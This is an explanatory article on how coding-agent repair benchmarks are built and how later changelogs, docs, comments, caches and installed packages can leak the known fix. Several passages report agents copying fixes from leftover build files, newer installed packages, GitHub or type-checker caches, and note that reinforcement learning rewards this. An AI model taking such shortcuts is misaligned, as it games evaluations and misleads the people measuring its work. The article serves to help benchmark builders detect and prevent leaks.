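# Changelogs, documentation, comments and version metadata that reveal the fix in repository snapshots

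## How repair tasks are made from real projects, and what counts as information from after the fix

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results, repeating these steps until it stops with a finished change. The laboratories that build such agents train and test them largely on repair tasks, which are made from bugs that a real project has already fixed. The agent receives the bug report and the project's files as they stood before the fix, and has to find a fix of its own. The task is meaningful only if the files don't contain the known fix, but sometimes they do. A changelog, a page of documentation, a code comment or a newer copy of the project among the installed packages can date from after the fix and describe or contain it.

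### From a merged fix to a task

Most open-source projects keep their code in git, a program that stores its history as a chain of commits. Each commit records the state of every file at one moment, so anyone can restore that state later. Users report bugs in issues. Developers propose fixes as pull requests, which are sets of changes that the maintainers review and, if they accept them, merge into the main code.

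These habits produce nearly everything a repair task needs. SWE-bench, the benchmark that made the format standard, draws on twelve Python projects. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how its human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, was built. The makers collected merged GitHub pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. They ran the tests, kept the cases in which at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, and dropped any that would not install or run. Software engineers then removed vague issues and overly strict tests.

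In a repair task, the base commit is the recorded state of the project before the repair, and the snapshot is the copy of the files at that state, which the agent works on. The fix commit is the change in which the project's developers repaired the bug. Task makers split that change by file. The edits to source code become the gold patch, a reference solution that the agent never sees, and the edits to tests become the hidden tests, which decide whether the agent's change is acceptable. In SWE-bench, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a change has to pass both the tests that failed because of the bug and a set of older tests that check whether the change broke anything else in the project.

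All of this runs in a task image, a container that holds the snapshot, the other packages it depends on, and system tools. *MEnvAgent* (2026), which concerns building such containers automatically, describes the environment as a triplet (*B*, *P*, *T*), where *B* is a ready-made base image, *P* is a sequence of installation commands, and *T* is a test configuration that puts the hidden tests in place and runs them. *R* is the snapshot, and *R*<sub>fix</sub> is the snapshot with the gold patch applied. The task is valid if the tests fail on *R* and pass on *R*<sub>fix</sub>. This condition shows that the tests can distinguish the broken project from the repaired one, but it does not check what else *B* and *P* have brought in, so a task image that contains the answer in plain text can still pass.

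The last part is the reward, usually 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they do not. No human has to grade anything, so the method scales. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a pipeline in which agents do most of the building by exploring the project, installing its dependencies and writing the test script. The pipeline produced roughly 64,000 validated tasks, too many for people to inspect every task image by hand, and 38,000 of them went into training.

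### The dates of a task

A repair task has several dates, and many problems come from treating them as one. The table uses invented dates for a bug that developers fixed in 2020 and someone turned into a task in 2026.

| Date | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base commit | The project reached the state that the snapshot should reproduce | 3 March 2020 |
| Fix commit | The developers repaired the bug | 10 March 2020 |
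| Release with the fix | The project published the first version that contains the whole repair | 14 March 2020 |
| Publication of each dependency | Other projects published the package versions that the task image contains | 2017 to 2026, one date per package |
| Build of the image | The task maker ran the installation commands | 9 June 2026 |

Nothing in the task image should date from after the cut-off date, and the natural choice for that date is the date of the base commit. Building the image later does not automatically break this rule, since a file copied in 2026 from a commit of March 2020 is still a file from March 2020. The main risk comes from installation commands, because a command that requests a package without naming a version normally fetches the newest suitable one on the day of the build. If another tool in the image depends on the project under repair, the command may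 also fetch a second, newer version of that project (an installed copy) in which the bug is already fixed.

Pipelines differ in which commit they use as the base. Suppose a developer branches off from the main code on Monday and writes a repair that is merged on Friday, while colleagues merge other work in between. *SWE-Next* (2026), another pipeline for making tasks, uses Friday's state, just before the merge. *K2-Horizon* uses Monday's, the last state the two branches share, and reports that the base commit recorded on a pull request differs from it in about 15% of cases. Either choice can make a sound task. But documentation added to the main code on Wednesday is part of Friday's snapshot and later than Monday's, so anyone who checks dates has to use the same base commit as the pipeline that made the snapshot.

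How far apart are the fix and its release? The best records concern security bugs, because public databases track them. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, the main package system for Java. Their definitions carry over well to repair tasks:

- The fix date is the time of the commit that resolves the vulnerability, or of the earliest such commit if there are several.
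- The release date is the time of the first release that contains all of those commits.
- The disclosure date is the day on which the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, published its entry.

The difference between "earliest" and "all" matters because 23.9% of the vulnerabilities took more than one commit to fix. A release made partway through such a series of commits contains part of the repair even though it predates the official release date. A snapshot taken just before the last commit also contains part of the repair.

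Hasan and colleagues could put all the events in order for 593 of the vulnerabilities. In about 82% of these, the fixed release came out before the disclosure, so a task maker who used disclosure as the cut-off would usually let in fixed packages. In the other 106 cases, the disclosure came first, and the median wait for a fixed release ranged from about 2 days to about 140, depending on the severity of the bug and the order of events. During that wait, a description of the vulnerability is public but no fixed release exists. The study also found 25 cases in which another project adopted the fix through Maven's development builds before it was released, so a package can contain a fix before that fix's release date.

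Hasan and colleagues give no figure for the lag between fix and release, but an older study, *Open or Sneaky?* (Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams, 2021), found a median of under 4 days across some 2,000 security advisories from seven package systems. The lag is probably longer for the bugs in most repair tasks, because security fixes are urgent, while an ordinary bug fix may well sit in the main code until the next scheduled release. Even so, a package released in the week after the base commit can already contain the fix.

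Comparing version numbers instead of dates can mislead, because projects often maintain several branches at once, such as 1.x and 2.x, and release the fix separately on each. In the same study, 28.1% of the advisories had more than one fixed release. Version 1.9.8 can therefore be released after version 2.0.0 and contain a fix that 2.0.0 lacks. Version metadata, meaning version numbers, release dates and package records, helps place a file in time only if the file's branch is known.

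### What makes material "later"

Later material is text, code or metadata in the task image that somebody wrote after the base commit and that bears on the fix. The cutoff is the base commit because developers often write about a repair before they finish it, for example in a documented workaround or in the first of several commits.

Without the first condition, ordinary evidence would count as a leak. Suppose that two years before the bug report, a developer wrote a comment saying that a function mishandles empty lists. The comment may make the repair obvious, but the developer who fixed the bug could read it too, and finding such comments is part of the job. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, a report on a small coding agent, apply this rule when they judge whether an agent cheated. They do not count text that matches the gold patch as a leak if it is already in the files at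 the base commit. Such a match can be innocent, for instance because the gold patch only moves existing code, or because the agent copied a pattern from a neighbouring file. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, similarly defend issues in which the reporter suggests a fix. Other researchers had called these leaked solutions, but Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often include such suggestions.

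*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) counts it as leakage when an old commit happens to contain the answer to a regression, a bug that a change introduced into code that used to work. Kim and colleagues instead consider it ordinary debugging to read old commits to trace a regression, even if the old code resembles the gold patch. Their rule seems better for repair tasks, since the maintainers had access to the same old commit. A benchmark meant to measure repair without precedent could reasonably count such commits as leakage, as long as its documentation says so.

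Without the second condition, nearly every task image would fail. A release note about a new Turkish translation from the month after the base commit is later but harmless, as is a newer version of an unrelated compression library. Removing all such material takes effort and can break the installation, without making the task fairer.

Whether information bears on the fix depends on the gold patch and the hidden tests, and the issue text alone can be a poor guide. OpenAI describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which a user reported that an option called `copy` had no effect. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, which says that the option is deprecated since version 0.22 and will be removed in 0.24. Nothing in the issue hints at this warning, so OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible. An agent that found the warning in a later installed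 copy of scikit-learn could have pasted it in. A reviewer who had read only the issue might think the warning was irrelevant to the fix.

Later material can reveal the fix without mentioning the bug. In the Maven study, 43% of the fixes were silent, with no public reference to the vulnerability, but anyone who compares the corrected code with the broken version can still see the repair.

Some researchers use broader or narrower definitions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts it as cheating when an agent reaches either information from after the base state or information that encodes the answer. This broad definition suits a study of what agents look for, since a search for a newer copy is relevant even if it finds nothing. Kim and colleagues require both conditions and add a third, that the material influenced the agent's submission, which suits judging a single run. The definition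 for snapshots uses only the first two conditions because a task maker needs to know about a leak before any agent has used it.

What counts as a leak also depends on what the task declares as its input. Documentation that developers write alongside a new feature would be information from after the fix in a repair task, but *Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent that text as the specification. Likewise, a task to carry a repair over from a newer branch to an older one has to include the newer branch.

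Besides the project's files, a model can get a known fix from git history, the web or its training text. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro can retain commits, branches and tags from after the base commit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's models, includes a run in which the agent downloaded the current version of the faulty file from GitHub. Because the projects are public, a model may also remember the fix from its training text, which Gui counts as honest work.

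### Testing and training

In a test, a leak inflates the score. The agent passes a task that it did not solve itself, and perhaps could not have, and an agent that looks for leaked answers ranks above an equally able one that does not. The benchmark's owner can repair the task and run the test again.

Leaked fixes can teach an agent to copy during training. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times and makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely in future. The reward depends only on the hidden tests, so a repair copied from an installed package gets the same reward as one the agent worked out. Copying is reinforced most strongly on tasks the model rarely solves by itself. *MiMo-V2.6* describes groups of 16 attempts at each task, in which the calculation of how strongly to reinforce an attempt starts with its reward minus the group's average. If 15 attempts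 fail without finding the fix and one copies it from a leftover file, the average is 1/16 and the difference for the successful attempt is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. If the other 15 had solved the task without copying, the average would be 1 and the difference zero.

Such shortcuts occur in training runs. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning for agents, found them in its trajectories, the full records of an agent's reasoning, commands and outputs on a task. In one case, the model copied the missing code from a build folder left in the environment. The team then removed, among other things, build products and installed copies of the target projects. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent fixing a bug in the testing tool pytest. The agent thought of the project's changelog, then installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix there.

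Gui's results suggest that models keep looking for leaked fixes even after the leaks are removed. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three runs each, with the network closed and all later commits removed. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, some of them in installed packages and system folders. The attempts clustered on the harder tasks, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Gui concludes that the models learned the shortcut in leaky training environments. That is plausible but not proven, because the experiment did not compare models trained with leaks against models trained without them. Looking for a newer version of a broken library is also sensible practice in everyday programming, and a model could have learned it from ordinary text about programming.

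## Which ways of building a snapshot leave later text in the files

The usual way to build a snapshot is to restore the commit just before the fix. Some task makers instead start from a newer version of the project and remove the fix, so they don't have to get old code to install and run. Anything they miss stays in the files, where an agent can read it.

### The tabread example

An invented Python package, tabread, illustrates the differences. It reads tables from text files, but a bug makes it drop empty fields, so the row `a,,c` comes out as two fields instead of three. The base commit dates from 3 March 2025, when the version number in the files is 2.4.0.dev0. This means the developers are working towards 2.4.0 but have not released it. Issues and pull requests share one series of numbers, and the highest so far is #415.

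On 10 March, a developer opens pull request #418 and merges it the same day. It fixes the bug by adding a parameter called `keep_empty`. It also adds three pieces of text:

- a changelog line: "Add `keep_empty` to stop the reader from dropping empty fields (#418)"
- a note in the documentation: "New in 2.4: the `keep_empty` parameter"
- a comment in the part of the code that writes tables: "Read these files back with `keep_empty=True`"

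Nothing else enters the main code between 3 and 10 March. The project releases version 2.4.0 on 2 April.

The table lists which of these texts remain in the snapshot if the task maker does no further cleaning.

| How the task maker builds the snapshot | Changelog line | "New in 2.4" note | Code comment | Version in the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the base commit | No | No | No | 2.4.0.dev0 |
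| Split fix, with the text committed before the code: restore the state between the two commits | Yes | Yes | No | 2.4.0.dev0 |
| Take the fix commit and undo only the lines that make `keep_empty` work | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.4.0.dev0 |
| Take the newest version and reverse every file that #418 changed | Only if the reversal misses it | Only if the reversal misses it | Only if the reversal misses it | 2.4.0 or newer |
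| Delete the `keep_empty` feature from version 2.4.0 | Unless deleted too | Unless deleted too | Unless deleted too | 2.4.0 |
| Unpack the 2.4.0 release archive and undo only the lines that make `keep_empty` work | If the archive includes the changelog | If the archive includes the documentation | Yes | 2.4.0 |

### Restoring the commit before the fix

Restoring the base commit also restores the old changelog, documentation and comments. For each bug, iBugs, an early collection of Java bugs, provides the project's files from right before and right after the developers committed the fix. SWE-bench installs each project at the commit that the pull request builds on. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the approach and made 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python projects.

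Restoring a commit does not remove files that the developers never committed, though, including most compiled code and caches. If a task maker builds the newest version of tabread and then goes back to the commit of 3 March, a compiled file that contains `keep_empty` can remain. Submodules, which are other repositories nested inside the project, also stay at their newer commits unless the task maker updates them. It is safer to restore the base commit in a fresh copy and then build the project.

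The software installed alongside a snapshot can also be newer than the snapshot. Badertdinov and colleagues group tasks by version, so that 1.2.3 and 1.2.7 both belong to group 1.2, and look for one set of installation instructions per group. A language model writes these instructions after reading files such as the README and the setup script from the newest base commit in the group. They reason that developers usually keep dependencies compatible within a minor version, and that later commits often repair installation problems. An older task in the group may therefore get packages that suit a later state of the project. However, they describe no step that copies newer project files into the snapshot.

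### Fixes that take several commits

Restoring the commit before the fix works only if the task maker knows where the fix begins, because a pull request often contains several commits. If the maintainers squash them into one when they merge, the state before that commit is the right base. But if they replay the commits one by one onto the main branch, the state before the last commit already contains the earlier commits' changes.

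Suppose the tabread developer had split #418 into two commits, with the changelog line and documentation note in the first and the code in the second. A pipeline that treats the second commit as the whole fix would produce a snapshot whose changelog and documentation already describe `keep_empty`. The usual validation would accept this task because the added text doesn't affect the hidden tests. If the code had come first, the snapshot would already contain the fix, the tests would pass immediately, and validation would reject the task.

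The best evidence on split fixes again comes from security bugs. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) collected 25,113 National Vulnerability Database entries that link to patches in open-source projects, and 1,646 of them (about 7%) link to more than one patch. Hasan and colleagues found a much higher share for Maven, perhaps because database entries do not always link every commit. Qi and colleagues describe one entry that omits a commit the listed patches depend on.

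Three security researchers sorted the 1,646 cases by hand. An entry could go into more than one category, and these were the largest:

- In 830 cases, developers fixed the same vulnerability separately on several branches or in several projects.
- In 641 cases, the first fix was incomplete.
- In 128 cases, developers committed changelogs, other documentation or tests separately from the fix.

The 128 cases are the closest match to the split version of #418. In CVE-2020-13397, for example, one commit adds a check that prevents the program from reading outside its memory, and another records this in the changelog. Qi and colleagues give the time between the first and last commit for 107 such cases. It was more than a day in 39 of them and more than 360 days in one.

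These figures show that developers do separate text from code, but not how many snapshots would leak the fix. Restoring the state before the fix leaves out a changelog line added after it. Qi and colleagues note that documentation can lag behind the fix, but do not count how often the documentation comes first.

Incomplete fixes are more common and probably a bigger problem. In CVE-2012-0038, the Linux file system XFS read a number from disk without checking its size. The first patch added an upper limit, but the code stored the number as a signed integer, so a very large value could become negative and pass the check. Eighteen days later, a second patch made the integer unsigned. If a task is built from the second patch, its snapshot already contains the limit from the first patch and any text added with it.

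A snapshot with a partial fix can still be a fair task if the bug report describes only what remained broken. If the agent gets the original report, however, the snapshot already contains part of the answer. Workarounds can have a similar effect. For CVE-2023-4226, a vulnerability in the learning platform Chamilo, developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders, then changed the upload code 16 days later. A snapshot taken between those changes would point the agent to the upload code.

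Copies between branches also complicate the choice of cut-off date. Suppose the tabread developers copy the repair to the older 2.3 branch on 20 March, and a task maker builds a task from that copy. The base commit, which is the state of the 2.3 branch just before the copy, does not contain the repair, but by then the fix has been public for ten days. A tutorial about `keep_empty` written on 15 March is older than the base commit, so a check that compares dates would let it through. For a task like this, the cut-off date should be the date of the base commit for the earliest fix on any branch. Some projects also copy changelog entries between branches, so a branch could list the fix before it has the code.

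Such delays are fairly common. Of the 753 cross-branch cases for which Qi and colleagues report a time, 197 (26%) took more than a day from first patch to last, and 10 took more than 360 days. Task makers will meet these delays more often in some projects than in others. In ImageMagick, which maintains several versions in parallel, about one in three vulnerability fixes in the data has several patches, compared with about one in 18 for Linux.

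Public records can also list the wrong commit. Qi and colleagues found 127 entries that list both the commit that introduced the vulnerability and the one that fixed it, without labeling which is which. One entry for the text editor Vim lists the commit just before the real fix, and the maintainer declined to correct it. A pipeline that takes its base commits from such records needs to check that each listed patch changes the faulty code.

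### Undoing the fix in a newer version

Defects4J is a collection of Java bugs for research on software testing and repair. Developers often mix a fix with new features or refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. A researcher who wants to study only the bug needs two versions that differ only in the fix, so the buggy versions in Defects4J are not simply old commits.

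Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014), in *Defects4J*, explain how they make such a pair. They compare two consecutive versions from the project's history, *V*<sub>*n*−1</sub> and *V*<sub>*n*</sub>, and review the differences by hand to isolate the part that repairs the bug. The later version serves as the fixed version, *V*<sub>fix</sub>. They then obtain the buggy version by taking the isolated repair out again:

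*V*<sub>bug</sub> = *V*<sub>fix</sub> − isolated repair

The buggy version therefore keeps any features and refactoring that came in with the fix. The database also records which historical commit preceded the fix, but only for reproducibility.

It is less clear whether the buggy versions keep release notes from the fix. The isolated repair covers only source code. Just and colleagues exclude fixes to documentation, configuration, build files and tests, and the maintainers' current documentation for Defects4J, which now has 854 bugs, gives a similar rule. Read literally, the procedure would leave a changelog line from the fix commit in place, because the patch does not remove it. But the maintainers do not say in either document whether they restore such files separately, or give an example of a buggy version with a later changelog line. Anyone using Defects4J for coding agents can check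 by comparing the changelog in each buggy version with the one in the commit before the fix.

Isolating the repair can also leave comments behind. The maintainers prune changes they consider irrelevant from the patch and subtract only the rest, so the pruned changes stay in the buggy version. In tabread, the comment about `keep_empty` is in the code that writes tables, while the bug is in the code that reads them. A careful reviewer would probably prune the comment from the patch, which would leave it in the snapshot.

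Many of Defects4J's tests contain material written after the bug was reported. In *Back to the Future!*, Chen, Rafi and colleagues (2023) traced the history of 1,655 tests that expose 809 of the bugs. Developers added 55% of these tests after someone reported the bug, and changed another 22% between the report and its resolution. In one case, a user reported a bug in August 2007, and developers added the test for it in July 2008, in the same commit as the fix.

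Chen and colleagues also measured how much such tests help fault localization tools, which use the tests that run each line of code, and whether those tests fail, to rank lines by how suspicious they are. When the tests lacked the developers' later knowledge, the average rank of the first faulty line got worse by up to 415%. This comparison used versions from before the bug report, so other differences between the versions may have contributed. Defects4J includes such tests on purpose because testing research needs them. Anyone turning it into repair tasks with hidden tests would have to remove them from the snapshot.

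Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, start from a much later point. They install the latest version of a project once and build all of its tasks on that installation, which saves a great deal of storage and manual work. One of their methods, PR Mirror, recreates old bugs by reversing past pull requests, mostly from 2023 onwards:

1. For each file that the pull request changed, a language model receives those changes and the file's current content.
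2. The model rewrites the file so that the changes are gone.
3. The pipeline combines the rewritten files into one patch and applies it to the latest version of the project.
4. If at least one test that used to pass now fails, the pipeline keeps the task.

Yang and colleagues first tried to reverse the pull requests with git alone. This failed for most of them because later work had moved or altered the surrounding code. In a sample of 100 pull requests from one project, they found that most of the changes were still present in the current version, but in a different place. A model can reverse changes that have moved, and this method produced 2,344 of the roughly 50,000 tasks in the dataset. As a check, they tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from the web framework Django and succeeded with 92. In 84 of these, exactly the same tests failed as in the original, and in the other 8 some of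 the tests no longer existed. The check concerns the code's behaviour, so it provides little evidence about whether the text around the code also matches the old state.

Whether PR Mirror restores release notes seems to depend on how they got into the project. The model rewrites every file that the pull request changed. If those files include changelogs and documentation, the model should remove all three texts that #418 added to tabread. Yang and colleagues do not discuss changelogs separately, so their pipeline may treat them differently from code.

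Reversing a pull request leaves any text that was added outside it. Some projects ask developers to write each changelog entry in its own small file, then merge these files into the changelog at release. If tabread did this, #418 would never have touched the changelog, and reversing #418 would leave the entry there. A tutorial from May that uses `keep_empty` would also remain.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the project is "out of sync" with the time of the pull request. They worry that the bug may behave differently or that line numbers in the issue may be wrong. They suggest installing a version from closer to the date of the issue, which would also reduce later text. They do not report that any of their tasks leaks a fix through such text, so for now leakage is a risk implied by the method.

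Most SWE-smith tasks contain new bugs that a program or a model inserted, so no developer has written about the fix. But a model prompted to insert a bug tended to add a comment pointing out where it was, so Yang and colleagues had to forbid such comments in the instructions.

The team has since begun making tasks with another tool, SWE-gen, according to a post by SWE-bench (2026). SWE-gen also downloads a version of the project that contains the fix, then applies a patch that undoes the pull request. Its reference solution contains all of the pull request's changes except those to tests and the configuration of automatic checks. If the reversing patch covers the same files as the reference solution, it removes the changelog line in #418 along with the code.

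The tool's documentation calls the starting point "HEAD", which is ambiguous. If it means the last commit of the pull request, the snapshot should be nearly identical to the base commit. If it means the newest commit in the project, text from later commits can remain, as it can with PR Mirror.

### Deleting a feature from a recent version

Some task makers remove a working feature and ask an agent to write it again. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used this method to train its model Composer 2.5. An agent receives a project with many tests and deletes code and files until a particular feature is gone but the rest still works. The task is then to rebuild that feature, and the feature's tests determine the reward.

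If a task maker deletes `keep_empty` from version 2.4.0, the project never existed in the resulting form, so there is no historical commit to compare the snapshot with. Checking dates doesn't help much either, because the changelog line and the documentation note are no newer than the rest of the files, even though both describe what the agent has to write. To catch them, the cut-off date would have to be 3 March, before the feature existed, and much of the snapshot would then fail the check.

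What remains in the files depends on how thoroughly the agent deletes the feature. Its instructions, as Cursor describes them, concern whether the project still works and whether the feature is gone. A leftover changelog line affects neither, so the tests give the agent no reason to remove it. Code that calls the deleted function would usually break, forcing the agent to deal with it. This suggests that text is more likely to survive than code. Some of that text may be left on purpose to specify the feature.

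Cursor reports that a model found information about deleted code in a cache left by a Python type checker, a program that checks code for mismatched kinds of data. The model worked out the cache's file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function, meaning its name and the inputs it takes. For `keep_empty`, a signature would reveal most of the design, though not the code that makes it work.

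Running tests or a type checker before the deletion can create caches like this, and people who make these tasks normally check that a feature works. Deleting the source files does not update the caches.

### Editing a release archive back

A task maker can also start from a release archive, the compressed folder of source code that a project publishes with each version. This may be the only option for an old project whose repository has disappeared. Qi and colleagues found that some early patches in their data were no longer at their original addresses, although the researchers could trace outdated repository addresses to new ones.

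The archive of tabread 2.4.0 dates from 2 April, more than three weeks after the fix. If the task maker undoes only the change to the reading code, the snapshot keeps whatever the developers wrote in those weeks, such as a longer explanation of `keep_empty` or a second example. Developers also tend to add text when they prepare a release. They put a version and a date above the new changelog entries, and they may add advice on upgrading.

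Archives can contain files that the repository never had. A Python source archive normally includes a metadata file that contains the version number and often the full README. A task maker who changes the version back to 2.4.0.dev0 in the source code may overlook the version number in this file. Some archives also leave out the documentation or the tests, so the snapshot can lack material that a developer would have had on 3 March.

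SWE-bench, SWE-smith, SWE-gen and Defects4J start from version control, so they provide no evidence on how often edited archives leak. The archive of the previous release, from the 2.3 series, would contain nothing about #418, so it would need no editing. But it would also lack everything else the developers had added for 2.4 by 3 March, and the gold patch might not apply to it.

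## What changelogs, documentation, deprecation notices, comments and version numbers give away

Some leftover text barely helps an agent. A changelog line that reads "fixed a crash" adds little to a bug report that already describes the crash. But a line that names a new parameter can determine whether an agent's fix passes the hidden tests, even if the line contains no code.

### Five levels of leaked information

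Later material can be graded by the most useful thing an agent can learn from it:

1. Existence: the developers changed something because of the bug.
2. Location: which file, class or function they changed.
3. Behaviour: what the repaired program does.
4. Names: the exact functions, parameters or messages that the hidden tests expect.
5. Code: the lines that make up the repair.

A text can skip levels. A comment may mention a new parameter without explaining what it does, for example.

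Knowing that a bug exists usually helps an agent little, because it already has a bug report. It can matter when the report leaves open whether the behaviour is a bug. In the scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` option, OpenAI points out that an agent first has to work out whether the behaviour is intended.

A clue to the fix's location is more useful. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the average gold patch in SWE-bench Verified changes about 14 lines in 1.24 files. When a repair is that small, finding where to make it may be much of the work.

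Documentation of the intended behaviour can help identify the right fix when several repairs fit the report. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* gives an example from PHP, whose `range()` function crashed when it received a number and an empty list. A programmer could stop the crash by rejecting any input that isn't a string where the code expects one, and the project's older tests would still pass. But the developers wanted `range(9.9, '0')` to keep working, and they added a test for it. One sentence about this in the documentation would rule out the stricter repair. Such cases may be common, since about a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches in the same paper that stopped the reported crash failed the developers' own tests.

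Text rarely contains the fix's code unless the fix is very short. In one Django task, the pattern for valid usernames wrongly allows a line break at the end, and the fix replaces the final `$` with `\Z`. Documentation that printed the new pattern would contain almost the whole fix.

The table grades the traces of pull request #418 that can remain in a tabread snapshot.

| Trace | What an agent can learn from it | Highest level |
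|---|---|---|
| Changelog line | The reader gets a parameter called `keep_empty`, which stops it from dropping empty fields | Names |
| "New in 2.4" note | The parameter's name and, if the note is under a particular function, where it belongs | Names |
| Comment in the writing code | The reader accepts `keep_empty=True`, and the default is probably `False`, since otherwise nobody would need to set it | Names |
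| Later tutorial | The name, and probably an example with its output | Names |
| Signature in a type checker's cache | The name, its place among the other parameters and perhaps its type | Names |
| Compiled file from a newer build | The repaired code, in a form that an agent can run or translate back | Code |
| README in a release archive's metadata | Whatever the README says about `keep_empty` | Depends on the README |
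| Version 2.4.0 | The files may come from a release that contains the fix | Existence, as a hint |
| Version 2.4.0.dev0 | Nothing, because this is the correct version for the base commit | None |

### Why a name can decide a task

Suppose the hidden test for #418 contains these lines:

```python
rows = tabread.read("cells.txt", keep_empty=True)
assert rows[0] == ["a", "", "c"]
```

An agent that makes the reader keep empty fields in all cases has fixed the reported bug, and `a,,c` now comes out as three fields. The test still fails because it calls `read` with a parameter named `keep_empty`, which the agent's version doesn't have, so Python stops with an error at the first line. The bug report doesn't mention that name, and an agent could just as well have chosen `skip_blank=False`. An agent that can see the changelog line, the note or the comment doesn't have to guess the name.

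OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developers' fix added a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions but the test file imports. Without this function, Python cannot load the test file, and every test in it fails.

OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details like this one. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed. SWE-Bench Pro has the same problem. OpenAI's audit of it, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, with overly strict tests among the main reasons.

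In another 18.8% of the 138 tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. In one of these, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request resolved three issues, but the task description covers only one. The pull request's summary includes the line "`nthroot_mod` now supports composite moduli". If release notes with that line had stayed in the snapshot, an agent would have had reason to implement more than the description asked for.

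In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1, and decided to implement it. OpenAI attributes this to release notes in the model's training data. If a repository snapshot contained the same release notes, they could help a model that had not seen them in training.

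Jiang and colleagues use a mechanical method to find such names for Doc2Feat-Bench, where the agent implements a feature from its documentation. Let Δ<sub>source</sub> be the names that the developers' change adds to source files, Δ<sub>test</sub> the names it adds to test files, and *D* the names in the documentation that the agent receives. The names that the tests need and the agent lacks are then

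*H* = (Δ<sub>source</sub> ∩ Δ<sub>test</sub>) − *D*

The benchmark has one version that gives the agent these names as hints and one that does not, so users can decide how much leakage they accept. In 276 of its 634 tasks, the tests initially fail with import or attribute errors, which are typical of missing names. Bug fixes probably produce fewer such errors because they add fewer new names. According to Jiang and colleagues, SWE-bench discards tasks with these errors, although it evidently kept the pylint task.

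Task makers can also put the names in the task description. *FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark for building features, describes the required interfaces in its prompts. If the prompt for the tabread task mentioned `keep_empty`, most of the traces in the table would lose their value. But this doesn't work for every test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised edition of SWE-Bench Pro, drops tasks whose tests check how the reference patch happens to be written, because describing that to the agent would give the solution away.

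### Changelogs and news fragments

A changelog lists a project's changes by release. It is usually a file in the top folder with a name such as CHANGELOG, CHANGES, HISTORY or NEWS, but large projects often keep a separate page of release notes for each version in the documentation folder. In many projects, the developer who makes a change adds its changelog entry in the same pull request. In others, a maintainer writes all the entries shortly before a release.

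Some projects keep each changelog entry in a small file, called a news fragment, until release. The program that combines the fragments normally deletes the originals, so they are most likely to remain in a snapshot taken between the merge of a pull request and the next release. Their file names often contain the issue or pull request number and the type of change. In tabread, the file name `418.feature.rst` would show an agent that #418 exists before it opened the file.

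Changelog entries vary a lot in how much they reveal. Debian, a Linux distribution, hosts the changelog of hatch-fancy-pypi-readme, a small packaging tool. An entry under the dated heading for version 25.1.0 states that the tool now replaces `$HFPR_PACKAGE_NAME` with the package's name, which gives both the new behaviour and the exact name of the placeholder. The heading also links to a comparison of the code in two releases, but an agent without web access can't open it.

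Many other entries are just the title of a pull request and its number. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann, 2026) quotes one from the speech toolkit SpeechBrain: "fixing the convtasnet causal=True bug". An agent could infer from this where the bug is and which setting triggers it, but not how the developers fixed it. Of the 20,864 entries in the paper's data, 53.3% either have this short form or just credit contributors. But a few projects write most of these, and in the median project the share is 6%.

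In a November 2026 study, Modrzejewski and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how often release notes mention code that a release removes. They compared consecutive releases of 49 Python audio packages and listed every public module (a file of code that other programs can import) that had been removed. They counted a removed folder of modules once, which left 1,211 removals, and searched for each name in the notes of the release that removed it.

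The release notes contained the removed module's name in 8.9% of cases. That overstates the rate because a module called `data` matches any sentence with that word in it. Two of the researchers checked 50 matches by hand and agreed that 24 referred to the removed module, which lowers the estimate to 4.3%. For public functions and classes removed from modules that remained, the uncorrected figure was 7.4% in releases with notes.

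Three language models were also used to check the notes for announcements in any wording. By majority vote, they found one for 30.1% of the removals. For example, the notes of the acoustics library pyroomacoustics included a "complete refactor of libroom into C++" without naming the removed module, `c_package`. No one checked the models' judgments against those of human readers, so 30.1% is a rough figure.

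The study suggests that changelogs often omit exact names, even for changes that break other people's code, and that they can describe a change without any of the words a reviewer would search for. But it offers little evidence of how often changelogs reveal bug fixes. Leaks mostly concern what a fix adds, and maintainers have more reason to advertise a new parameter than a deleted file. According to the models' labels, new capabilities were the largest category of full-sentence entries, at 36.5% in the median project.

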